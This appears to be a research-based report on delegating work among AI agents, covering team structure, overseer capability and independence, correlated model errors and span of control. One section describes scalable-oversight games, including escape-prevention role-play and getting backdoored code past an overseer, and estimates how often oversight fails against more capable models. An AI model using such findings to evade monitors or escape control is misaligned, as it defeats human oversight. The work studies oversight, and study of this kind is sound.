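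The effect of adding agents depended on the model. As teams grew from one to nine agents, those using Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents and then got worse. Teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five agents under an orchestrator, and peaked at a smaller size when they worked as peers. The average number of turns rose from 7.2 for a single agent to 27.7 for an orchestrator with three subagents, and to 44.3 for the hybrid. The paper fits a curve to averages like these and predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. It infers a hard limit of three or four agents on a fixed budget, but the Flash teams' peak at seven suggests that the limit is less firm.

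The study also proposes that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The benchmarks roughly follow this pattern, but the statistical support is weaker than the paper claims. The relevant effect, the interaction between a single agent's success rate and the number of agents, stopped being significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounted for similarity among runs on the same benchmark. The tendency of teams to do better on tasks that single agents also do well on remained significant, but that is much less surprising.

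The formula picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations that weren't used to fit it. For three newer models, it wrongly picked the hybrid every time. It's also unclear how equal the computation was. The researchers say they matched it, but a single agent could take at most ten steps, while three subagents could take up to 45 between them.

### Why the experiments disagree

The findings disagree partly because the researchers changed different things. Żywot and colleagues varied size and reasoning separately, so their experiment tests whether the two have different effects. With 8B models in both roles, reasoning in the orchestrator raised the GAIA score from 12.7% to 23.0%, while reasoning in the subagents raised it to only 15.8%. Reasoning also added 0.6 seconds per question in the orchestrator, compared with 6.1 in the subagents. However, the experiment used a single family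 of small models, and reasoning helped equally in either role on a test that required combining facts from several sources.

The other explanations are mostly conjecture. One is that the strong model should go where the team would otherwise lose information. A predictor that sees only a summary depends completely on the compressor that wrote it. But the aggregator in the study by Lee and colleagues could search the agents' full records, so a strong aggregator could recover what a weak agent had found but left out of its answer.

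They did test the value of those records. With the same 30-billion-parameter model in both roles, the average score was 47.9 when the aggregator could search the full records, 42.6 when it saw only the final answers, and 41.2 when it saw a summary of each record. On a set of hard medical questions, the aggregator scored 28.0 with the full records and 7.4 with the summaries. Losing information therefore lowers scores, but another experiment would have to swap the models between roles, both with and without access to the records, to show that this determines which role needs the strong model.

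The tasks may also differ in whether planning or execution is harder. In the building system, the hard part was choosing among 72 tools and calling them in the right order. Half of the runs scored above 70% and 46% scored below 30%, which is consistent with one early planning mistake ruining the rest of a run. In web research, the plan may be obvious and finding the right page may be the hard part. This difference could explain why the two experiments favoured different roles, but so could their different models and scoring.

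A delegator can't predict from general capability scores how much performance a team will lose by mixing strong and weak models. On the general intelligence index that Kim, Gu and colleagues used, the weak model was 12 points below the strong one for GPT, 13 for Claude and 18 for Gemini. Compared with the all-strong team, the mixed teams lost an average of 14 points for GPT, 3.5 for Claude and 16.5 for Gemini. GPT and Claude thus had nearly the same capability gap but very different losses, though three families are too few to rule out an effect of the gap.

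### Finding the bottleneck

If a plan works with probability *P* and the executing agents complete a working plan with probability *E*, the team succeeds with probability *P* × *E*. If *P* is 0.6 and *E* is 0.9, raising *P* by 0.05 adds 4.5 percentage points to the success rate, while raising *E* by 0.05 adds 3. The strong model should improve whichever step is weaker, and planning may no longer be that step after a better planner joins.

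In the earlier software repair pairings, one team used MiniMax-M2.7 as both planner and executor. Replacing its planner with GPT-5.4 helped twice as much as replacing its executor, so the planner was the greater limit on the team's performance. Once GPT-5.4 was the planner, using it as the executor too was no longer worth the extra cost.

A delegator can run the same test on its own tasks with four teams, one for each combination of weak and strong models in the two roles. It should compare costs as well as scores. When eight agents attempt a task in parallel, the aggregator that Lee and colleagues describe adds only 5.7% to the cost. If the strong model costs ten times as much per token and uses as many tokens as the weak one, upgrading only the aggregator raises the total cost by about half, while upgrading only the eight agents makes it more than nine times as high.

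But using the strong model as the orchestrator isn't always the cheaper option. In the building system, under the most accurate planning mode, the orchestrator used about 4,600 tokens per request, while the specialists used about 1,150 in total. The orchestrator probably used most of its tokens to read descriptions of agents and tools.

For the GAIA teams led by Gemini 3 Flash, the subagents were the main expense. The team solved 67.9% of tasks at 14 cents per task with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the subagent, and 80.0% at 79 cents with Gemini as the subagent. The stronger subagents therefore added 12.1 percentage points for an extra 65 cents per task. With no overseer, they are worth it if the value of a correct answer plus the cost of a wrong one is more than about $5.40, which it easily is for most of the shop's code changes.

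### Small orchestrators that direct stronger models

Orchestrating may not require a strong model if a small one can learn the role. Ruan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash orchestrate about 2,000 runs on tasks outside the GAIA benchmark, then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate its decisions. With Gemini as the subagent, the training raised the GAIA score from 57.0% to 68.5%, recovering half of the loss from replacing Gemini with Qwen3-8B as orchestrator. The trained orchestrator made 56% more attempts, so part of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

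Orchestrating is therefore at least partly a separate skill that a model can learn without becoming more capable in general. The financial case is much weaker, because the trained team cost 68 cents per task, only 11 cents less than using Gemini in both roles. The team with Gemini in charge of DeepSeek got almost the same score, 67.9%, for about a fifth of the cost. When the subagents do most of the work, replacing the orchestrator with a cheaper model saves little.

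The untrained small orchestrator may also have limited its subagents' performance. Gemini alone scored 49.1% in the simple setup but 66.1% in OpenHands, a more elaborate framework for single agents. With the untrained Qwen3-8B as its orchestrator, Gemini scored 57.0%. Switching from OpenHands to this orchestrator would therefore have lowered Gemini's score by about nine points, and training the orchestrator would have gained only about two points over OpenHands.

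Reasoning might have helped here too. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with explicit reasoning switched off. In the other experiment, switching on reasoning for the same model as orchestrator nearly doubled its team's GAIA score. Switching it on is worth trying before collecting thousands of training examples.

*E3-ORCH* also trains a small orchestrator, but it learns when to pay for a stronger executor, which is a narrower skill than writing a brief that a stronger agent can use well.

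### When a large gap gets in the way

Tomašev and colleagues warn about an authority gradient, a term from aviation. If a captain is much more senior than the co-pilot, the captain may leave out things the co-pilot needs to know, and the co-pilot may see a mistake and say nothing. Among AI agents, a strong delegator may likewise overestimate what the delegatee can work out, and a delegatee trained to follow instructions may not challenge a bad one.

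Suppose the shop's strong delegator writes "make codes expire at midnight in the customer's time zone". A strong delegatee would notice that customers without an account have no stored time zone, and ask what to do about them. A weak one might use the server's time zone for those customers without mentioning it. The delegator could have worked from this brief itself, but the weak delegatee needed it to say how to handle customers without an account.

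Giving a subagent everything the delegator knows isn't a good solution. On 50 GAIA tasks, Ruan and colleagues compared giving subagents only an instruction, the instruction plus everything the orchestrator had seen, and the instruction plus background the orchestrator had selected. The paper reports average scores of 86%, 84% and 96%, but its results by level of difficulty add up to 42, 42 and 46 tasks out of 50, or 84%, 84% and 92%. The four-task difference is weak evidence that selecting the background helps, and sending everything showed no benefit over the instruction alone.

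More detailed instructions helped a little in the building system. When the orchestrator specified the tools and parameters in a two-stage plan, the team got 70% of the parameters right, compared with 63% when the specialists chose for themselves. The orchestrator first picked the agents and tools, then filled in the details using only the descriptions of those tools. When it had to read every description and write the whole plan at once, the team got 34% of the parameters right, so the delegator can be overloaded as well as the delegatee.

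Jiang, Xu and Dong also measured something close to deference. In 2,650 runs where the orchestrator gave detailed instructions, the specialists followed them 82.7% of the time. Specialists weaker than their orchestrator followed the plan 86.6% of the time, and those stronger than their orchestrator did so about 8% less often. This is consistent with an authority gradient, but the smallest model followed plans least often overall, at 77.9%. That may be because small models make more mistakes when following a plan, not because they disagree with it more often.

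Accuracy was 26.2% lower on average when specialists departed from the plan. This doesn't establish that specialists should always follow the plan, because the accuracy measure makes some departures look worse than others. It counts how many of the expected tools a team used, so leaving out a tool can lower the score but adding an unnecessary one can't. Leaving out a tool was the most common departure and was associated with a 39.1% drop in accuracy, while adding one made no significant difference.

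The specialists may also have departed from plans that were already bad, in which case they didn't cause the low scores. Changing a parameter was the exception, and was associated with a 9.9% improvement. A specialist that knows its own tools may be well placed to correct such details even when it should leave the overall plan alone.

A weak delegator has the opposite problem, because it may not recognise good advice. Replacing a strong orchestrator with a weak one over the same strong subagents lowered scores by 13 points with the GPT models, 1 with Claude and 14 with Gemini. Since the subagents stayed the same, the loss must have come from how the weaker orchestrator split the questions, briefed the subagents or used their answers. The total scores don't show which of these was responsible, but giving both orchestrators the same finished reports would.

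Weak agents mostly didn't outvote a strong one when they worked as peers. One GPT-5 with two GPT-5 nanos scored 51%, compared with 50% for three GPT-5s. The mixed Claude team scored 5 points more than its all-strong equivalent, and the mixed Gemini team scored 6 points less, but both differences could be due to chance. The weaker peers may have deferred to the stronger one during the debate, or different agents may have been right on different questions. If the weaker peers did defer, that would have helped, because the agent they deferred to was usually the better one.

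A delegator needs an executing agent that objects to bad briefs and accepts good ones. The shop could test this by taking 40 old briefs, putting a contradiction in half of them, and counting the agent's objections in each half. A faulty brief might, for example, ask the agent to leave the price logic alone and also to change how discounts round. An agent that objects to 15 of the faulty briefs and 2 of the sound ones is useful to a strong delegator and more useful to a weak one, which will write more faulty briefs. If the agent objects to only 2 of the faulty briefs, the delegator has to write correct briefs or have another agent check them before the work starts.

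## How capable and how independent an overseer must be

An overseer can be worse than the delegatee at a task and still check the work reliably, as long as the task has an easy check and the overseer uses it. For example, solving a Sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished one only means looking for repeated digits in 27 rows, columns and boxes. Many tasks have no such check, and even a very capable overseer may miss errors that it would have made itself.

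### Which tasks are easier to check than to do

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had open models with up to 72 billion parameters solve nine sets of problems and check each other's answers. They measured the benefit of a check by its *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the shop, the delegatee gets 80% of changes right. Of the changes the better overseer accepts, 95% are right, so its gain is 15 percentage points. The weaker overseer's gain is about 6.

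Gains were higher on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. For example, a model that can't name the enzyme that breaks down a drug can't tell whether a given answer is right. The models in this experiment had no search engine, which would have given them another way to check.

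Gains were also low for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). A well-known method, Freivalds' algorithm, checks such products quickly, although Lu, Teehan and colleagues explain the low gains by saying that the task has no shortcut for checking. To check whether A × B = C, the overseer picks a random column of numbers *r* and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. For 10-by-10 matrices, this takes about 300 multiplications instead of 1,000, and if the random numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 99, it misses a wrong product at most 1% of the time. The models apparently didn't use this method, so a delegator that knows a quick check should put it in the overseer's instructions.

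### How difficulty and the delegatee's strength affect the check

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how a check depends on the problem, the model that solves it and the model that checks the solution. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o in both roles, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checking models did not see the correct answers.

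Overseers rejected a smaller share of correct answers as problems got easier, but the share of wrong answers they caught followed no consistent trend. The likely reason is that an overseer often solves the problem itself and compares the answers. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39% of its false rejections.

Comparing answers in this way can be worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the overseer always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer and accepts the half of the wrong answers that match its own. Zhou and colleagues think this is why some overseers did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions.

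The delegatee's strength mainly affected the detection rate. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The weaker models more often contradicted themselves, got basic arithmetic wrong or gave no final answer. The stronger models' wrong solutions were more coherent, so they were harder to tell from right ones.

The pattern held for nearly all the overseers, including two that reasoned at length before giving a verdict. But the drop from 68% to 17% may be exaggerated. Both Qwen models come from the same company and may share blind spots. Some answer keys may also be wrong, in which case a strong solver's correct answer would count as an undetected error.

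With the same symbols as before (*p* for the delegatee's success rate, *a* for the share of correct results the overseer accepts and *d* for its detection rate), some algebra gives

gain = p(1 − p)(a + d − 1) / (share of results accepted)

An overseer that approves at random has a + d = 1, so its gain is zero. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the delegatee is nearly always right, because there are few errors to remove, and when it is nearly always wrong, because there are few correct results to keep. These three delegatees are invented, but the last two have the detection rates from the Qwen2.5-72B example:

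| Delegatee's success rate | Correct results accepted | Errors detected | Success rate among accepted results | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 70% | 70% | 21% | 11 points |
| 50% | 90% | 68% | 74% | 24 points |
| 90% | 98% | 17% | 91% | 1 point |

Replacing the second delegatee with the third cuts the error rate from 50% to 10%. But undetected errors fall only from 16% to 8% of all results, because the remaining errors are harder to catch. A delegator that upgrades its delegatee can't assume that its existing overseer will catch the same share of errors.

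In the experiments, gains were likewise largest for weak to medium models. On mathematics problems that models solved 70% to 80% of the time, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without a check and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. This was one of the more favourable cases. Over whole subject areas, the check mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model. These figures count only accepted answers, and the weaker model needs more attempts for each one because more of its answers are rejected.

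### When a stronger overseer adds little

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as overseers. GPT-4o was only slightly better on very easy problems, on very hard ones and when checking strong solvers. In these cases neither overseer raised the success rate by more than about 10 points, so the small gap between them doesn't show that the small model is good enough. Ten points can still be valuable, since going from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of the errors, but the delegator should first ask whether any model's unaided check is worth running.

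On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were also better overseers, with a correlation above 0.9, and using a stronger overseer made the most difference. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their accuracy at checking solutions differed by about 10 points. Being able to do a task therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent is good at finding other agents' mistakes in it.

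These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the detection rates are out of date. Their dependence on the delegatee's strength is more likely to persist, because as delegatees improve, they tend to stop making the obvious mistakes first.

An overseer may also do better by checking each step instead of the finished work. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a trained checker can turn a weak generator into a much stronger one under certain conditions. Suppose a task has ten steps and the delegatee gets each step right only 10% of the time. Alone, it would almost never finish correctly. If a perfect overseer makes it repeat each step until it gets it right, it will finish correctly after an average of about 100 attempts across the ten steps.

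Small flaws in the overseer matter a lot here. If it accepts 1% of wrong steps, the chance that all ten accepted steps are right is only 42%. If it also rejects half of the correct steps, the chance falls to 19%, because the extra attempts give it more opportunities to accept a wrong step. If it never accepted a wrong step, rejecting correct ones would only waste time. The theory also requires an overseer that can judge each step from the task and the steps before it, which is more plausible for a proof than for a website redesign. Even then, a series of correct steps may not lead to a solution.

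### Overseers weaker than their opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how success at oversight changes as the gap in capability grows. They had pairs of models play games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. Each model received two Elo ratings, the kind of rating chess players have, one for its play as an overseer and one for its play as the opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is

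1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%.

They then related these ratings to each model's general capability. They describe a player's rating in a game as flat until the player is capable enough to play at all, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once further capability no longer helps. If the slope of the rising part is 0.5, a model with 100 more points of general capability is rated 50 points higher at the game. The pattern appeared clearly in a simple counting game, where ratings stopped rising once models had found the perfect strategy.

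How much capability helped each side differed a lot between the four oversight games. In Debate, where a judge decides which of two debaters is right, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not. The pattern was similar in Wargames, a role-play in which the overseer tries to keep an AI from escaping. In Mafia, a party game about finding the hostile player, capability helped both sides, but helped the overseers more. In Backdoor Code, where the overseer has to recognise programs with a hidden function, capability helped the opponents more. More capable opponents were better at producing a program that worked, but no better at getting a working one past the overseer.

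Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the overseer's success against an opponent 400 points above it in general capability:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

At this gap, the estimate for Debate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, even though Debate looks much safer than the others.

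General capability here means a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Ratings in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377, a difference of only 274 points, so the 400-point estimates also assume that the straight lines continue beyond that range.

### Checking in stages

These estimates allow the overseer to use a series of intermediate models. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a somewhat more capable one, which then oversees the next. Each stage has a smaller capability gap than direct oversight would, but every stage has to succeed.

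Suppose that both slopes are 1, and that the final model is 500 points more capable in general than the first overseer. Its rating as an opponent is 300 points higher than the first overseer's rating as an overseer. With *G* for the general gap, *D* for this gap within the game and *n* equal stages, the chance that all stages succeed is

(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

With one stage, the overseer is 300 points behind and succeeds 15% of the time. With two stages, each overseer is 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. With three stages, each overseer is slightly ahead and succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

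G − D, here 200, is the overseer's advantage over an equally capable opponent. Changing it has a much larger effect than changing the number of stages:

| Stages | No advantage | 200-point advantage | 500-point advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% | 65% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% | 66% |
| 4 | 1% | 14% | 65% |

If the overseer has no advantage over the delegatee, extra stages of oversight only make things worse. A delegator should therefore first try to design the check to give the overseer an advantage, for example by letting the overseer run the code or requiring the delegatee to name its sources.

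Multiplying the stages' success rates assumes that the stages succeed or fail independently. If two stages each succeed 43% of the time, the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 43%, depending on how often their failures coincide. The scheme also assumes that a model that passes a check will oversee honestly at the next stage. In ordinary delegation, passing a check on its own code also doesn't show that an agent can check another agent's code.

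The opponents in the games had instructions to win. A delegatee that makes honest mistakes isn't trying to get them past the overseer, so the shop shouldn't use these percentages as forecasts. Chatbot Arena ratings also reflect what people like in an answer, which may not be what makes a good overseer. The experiments date from early 2025 and used models that are now old, and some comparisons were small, with 50 Wargames for each pair of models and 20 questions from each Debate dataset. For ordinary work, the most useful part of the study is probably its method, which measures separately how much capability helps the overseer and how much it helps the other side.

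### When the overseer shares the delegatee's mistakes

Suppose the shop's delegatee and overseer would each get 80% of changes right working alone, and the overseer misses an error exactly when it would have failed at that change itself. If the two agents' mistakes are independent, the overseer would have failed at 20% of the changes the delegatee gets wrong, so it catches 80% of the errors. If their mistakes are correlated and it would have failed at 60% of those changes, it catches only 40% of the errors.

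The delegatee gets 20% of changes wrong, so undetected errors rise from 4% to 12% of all changes. At this 40% detection rate, delegating with an overseer is worth no more to the shop than having the delegator do the work alone. Testing the overseer on a mix of other agents' errors wouldn't reveal the problem, because it could still catch 80% of those.

*Error consistency* measures how far two agents' failures coincide beyond what their success rates would lead one to expect. It is

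(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the two agents agree on a task if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two independent agents that each succeed 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of tasks. In the case with shared mistakes, they agree on 84%, so the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. It is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that always fail on the same tasks.

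### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. In a set of results from 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set from 349 models, where questions usually had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

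Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but by only 2 points in the first set and 7 in the second. Accuracy mattered much more in the first set, where agreement on wrong answers was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two excellent models from different companies may therefore be less independent than two mediocre ones.

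Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Their measure, CAPA, improves on error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option, not just its first choice. The first change matters for oversight because an overseer that compares answers will reject a wrong answer that differs from its own, even if its own is also wrong.

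The researchers then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy could explain some of this, since more accurate models deserve higher scores and may also be more similar to a good judge. But when the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

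In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If those scores are close to the models' true accuracy on the judged answers, the judge accepted at least 51% of the small Qwen model's errors and at least 33% of the Llama model's. Weaker models' errors are usually easier to detect, so the judge's similarity to the small Qwen model is a plausible reason it accepted a larger share of that model's errors, though one example can't establish this.

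Both studies may overstate how much models share blind spots. Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. Faulty answer keys would also make accurate models look more alike. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, and a model scores 90% while answering all of those questions correctly, half of its recorded mistakes come from the key. Every other model that knows the correct answers will have the same mistakes recorded. This could partly explain why similarity rises with accuracy. Tempting wrong answers are still a problem for an overseer, whatever makes them tempting.

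More recent studies have also found highly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. For models that handle images and text, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.67 within families (groups of related models, usually from one company) and 0.53 between families.

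### Is a different model family enough?

The usual remedy is to choose an overseer from another model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers and least when they checked their own. The more a solver's answers resembled the overseer's own, the more wrong answers the overseer accepted.

Models that reason at length gained almost nothing from checking their own answers in a separate step, possibly because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

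However, the advantage of overseeing solvers from other families is partly confounded with differences in strength. For a strong overseer such as a Qwen3 model, the other families include many weaker solvers, whose errors are easier to catch regardless of family. A fairer test would give each overseer two equally strong delegatees, one from its own family and one from another.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared as many errors as one from the same family. A Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model made more similar errors than the two Qwen models of different sizes. The study also replaced a single judge's verdicts with those of a combination of proposing and auditing models. The gain was largest (10.0 points) for the combination with the lowest error consistency with the judge it replaced (0.34),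 and smallest (3.0 points) for the one with the highest (0.65). This comparison covers only six combinations and two judges, but it suggests that using models that make different errors matters more than using models from different families. The most useful difference was in how readily the models gave a verdict.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from mixing model families. Retraining the same base model with a different random seed wasn't a good substitute for using a different model, since the two versions' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

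If a delegator has no record of errors yet, it can compare what the candidates write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a measure based on how well a compression program can shorten two models' outputs together, since outputs with more in common can be stored in less space. Across 38 models, the measure helped predict which pairs would fail together, beyond what similarity of meaning and capability could predict. It may help the delegator make a shortlist, but the delegator should still test the shortlisted overseers on real errors.

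### Tests, tools and an outside specification

A test can catch an error that every available model would make. Suppose both the delegatee and the overseer assume that a customer's day ends at midnight on the server. A test will still fail if it sets the customer's clock to one minute past midnight in Auckland and tries an expired code.

Checking code against an expected result works only if that result comes from a source other than the delegatee. If the delegatee misunderstands the task and writes the test itself, the wrong code will pass. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an overseer from a different model family reduces shared errors, but without an outside specification it still compares code with code rather than with what the user wanted. It can't notice a missing feature if nobody has told it that the feature should exist. The paper supports this with argument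 rather than experiment, but the argument is convincing for requirements that an overseer couldn't guess.

In the shop, the owner could write down five cases with the correct expiry times before the delegatee starts. These would probably improve the check more than a second reading by a different model. The overseer should also run the tests itself.

When no test exists, doing the same work in two different forms can help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a system that translates a description of a program into two formal languages and uses a logic solver to check whether the translations mean the same thing. On one set of tasks, when both translations were wrong, they agreed on the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time if they were in the same language and 21.9% if they were in different languages. On another set, the rates were 10.1%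 and 5.7%. Using two languages made wrong translations less likely to agree, but agreement is still far from proof that the translations are right.

A simpler step is to start the overseer in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found little benefit from this alone. Reviews by the same model scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original session on a measure that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

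### A weaker independent overseer or a stronger similar one

Suppose the shop can choose between two overseers that cost the same. The strong one accepts 98% of correct changes and catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share with the delegatee. The weak one accepts 90% of correct changes and catches 60% of the errors it doesn't share. It shares only a tenth of the delegatee's errors, so its overall detection rate is 54%, and checked delegation is worth about 34 dollars per change. The value of the strong overseer depends on how many errors it shares:

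| Errors the strong overseer shares | Its detection rate | Value per change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 72% | $52 |
| 50% | 45% | $35 |
| 70% | 27% | $25 |

The strong overseer is the better choice until it shares about 52% of the delegatee's errors. At 50%, it catches fewer errors than the weak one but is still better overall because it rejects good work less often. As errors become more harmful, false rejections matter less and the threshold falls towards 40%, where the two overseers catch the same share of errors.

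A weak overseer has to be much more independent than a strong one to be worth choosing, and the evidence gives little reason to think that weak models from other companies are that independent. Song had models review 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that contained 150 planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the originals. GPT-5.4 and a new session of the Claude model did about equally well, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than the Claude model.

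A strong outside overseer looked more promising as a supplement. One review by the Claude model and one by an outside model, GPT-5.4, found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the Claude model. But the combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing the models. The study is a single-author preprint, and its records of the Claude reviews are incomplete.

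A more important limit for choosing an overseer is that the errors were planted rather than made by the delegatee. The experiment therefore can't show whether the Claude model overlooks errors it would make itself, only that different reviewers notice partly different things. If a model does overlook its own kind of mistake, an outside reviewer would have a larger advantage on real work than it had in this experiment.

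The shop can compare its two candidates by giving both the same 50 wrong changes that this delegatee made in the past. Errors that both catch or both miss don't help to choose between them. If the weak overseer catches 14 errors that the strong one misses, and the strong one catches 9 that the weak one misses, a difference that large would arise by luck about 40% of the time, so the shop should choose the one that rejects fewer good changes. A split of 17 to 6 would be fairly good evidence that the weak overseer catches more of this delegatee's errors. The 50 errors have to include some that were found without an overseer, for example through customers' complaints. Otherwise, an overseer similar to the earlier one will look better than it is.

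## How many agents one overseer can handle, and how long chains of delegation can be

An overseer that catches 80% of one delegatee's errors may catch a much smaller share when it checks the work of ten. *Span of control* is the number of agents one delegator or overseer can manage at an acceptable error rate. *Span of Control* (Rogers, 1972) reports that classical management theorists put it at three to eight subordinates, but by then experts had begun to doubt that any fixed number was right.

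Suppose each of the shop's agents delivers one change a day, and the overseer's detection rate falls as the number of agents rises. The detection rates here are invented, and the other figures are the same as before:

| Agents | Errors detected | Daily value if an error costs $300 | Daily value if an error costs $600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 80% | $216 | $168 |
| 8 | 50% | $288 | $48 |
| 12 | 20% | $216 | −$360 |

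At 300 dollars per error, having eight agents is the best of these options, even though the overseer misses half of the errors. At 600 dollars, having four is best. A span that suits product descriptions may therefore be much too wide for the payment code.

An overseer can handle more agents if they are more reliable. Lijo's formula gave checking times per result of about 12 minutes for an agent that is wrong 10% of the time and 4 minutes for one that is wrong 2% of the time. If each agent delivers one result an hour, an overseer can therefore handle about 5 of the less reliable agents or 14 of the more reliable ones. An overseer that finds errors twice as fast could handle 7 or 8 of the less reliable agents rather than 10, because the extra speed makes it worthwhile to check each result more thoroughly.

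These are upper limits, since results don't arrive at even intervals. In the simplest queueing model, if an overseer is busy 80% of the time, the average wait for a check is four times as long as the average check.

One overseer can handle the fewest agents when their work is easy to do but hard to verify. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) identifies this kind of work as the worst scaling problem for human oversight. A faster delegatee makes the problem worse because it produces more work, and each piece still takes as long to check.

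### Economic models of the span

Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, look for the hierarchy that minimises the sum of wages and the cost of slow decisions. A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose there are 64 executing agents, and every delegator above them needs one hour per direct subordinate before the level below can start:

| Span at every level | Levels of delegators | Number of delegators | Total delay |
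| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 63 | 12 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 12 hours |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 16 hours |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 64 hours |

Wide spans save wages and narrow ones save time, up to a point.

Keren and Levhari's general result is that spans should widen towards the bottom of the hierarchy. In the example, if the top delegator has 4 delegators under it, each in charge of 16 agents, there are 5 delegators in all. If it has 16 delegators under it, each in charge of 4 agents, there are 17. The delay is 20 hours either way. Most delegators are at the lowest level, so a wider span there saves the most wages.

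If wages don't matter, the best span of control is the same at every level. The abstract of *Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979) mentions evidence that spans widen towards the bottom in businesses but are more uniform in armies, where cost is secondary.

Tomašev and colleagues cite this model for the claim that the best span depends on how much cost matters compared with performance and reliability. But the model's costs are wages and delay, so it only weakly supports the part about reliability.

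Patacconi's *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* accounts for the need to stop subordinates from duplicating each other's work. In its model, managers nearer the top have fewer direct subordinates. When specialisation brings large gains, greater urgency tends to give managers more direct subordinates and reduce the number of levels.

A different limit comes from the loss of control as orders and supervision pass through many levels. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, show that this loss may limit a firm's size if employees know when someone is monitoring them, but that the height of the hierarchy imposes no limit if they can't tell.

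That result relies on deterrence, so it applies to AI agents only to the extent that they behave differently when they expect a check. An agent that honestly misreads a time zone will do so whether or not anyone is watching. Random spot checks can help estimate such an agent's error rate, but they don't remove the errors in the unchecked work.

### How many agents people can supervise

US civil rules allow one person to control only one small drone at a time without a waiver. *GURU* (2026) contrasts this legal limit with what is technically possible. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that a single human can. Two trained commanders worked shifts at a US Army training site in 2021, directing ground and air robots through a virtual reality display. An algorithm estimated their workload, and 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates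 counted as overload.

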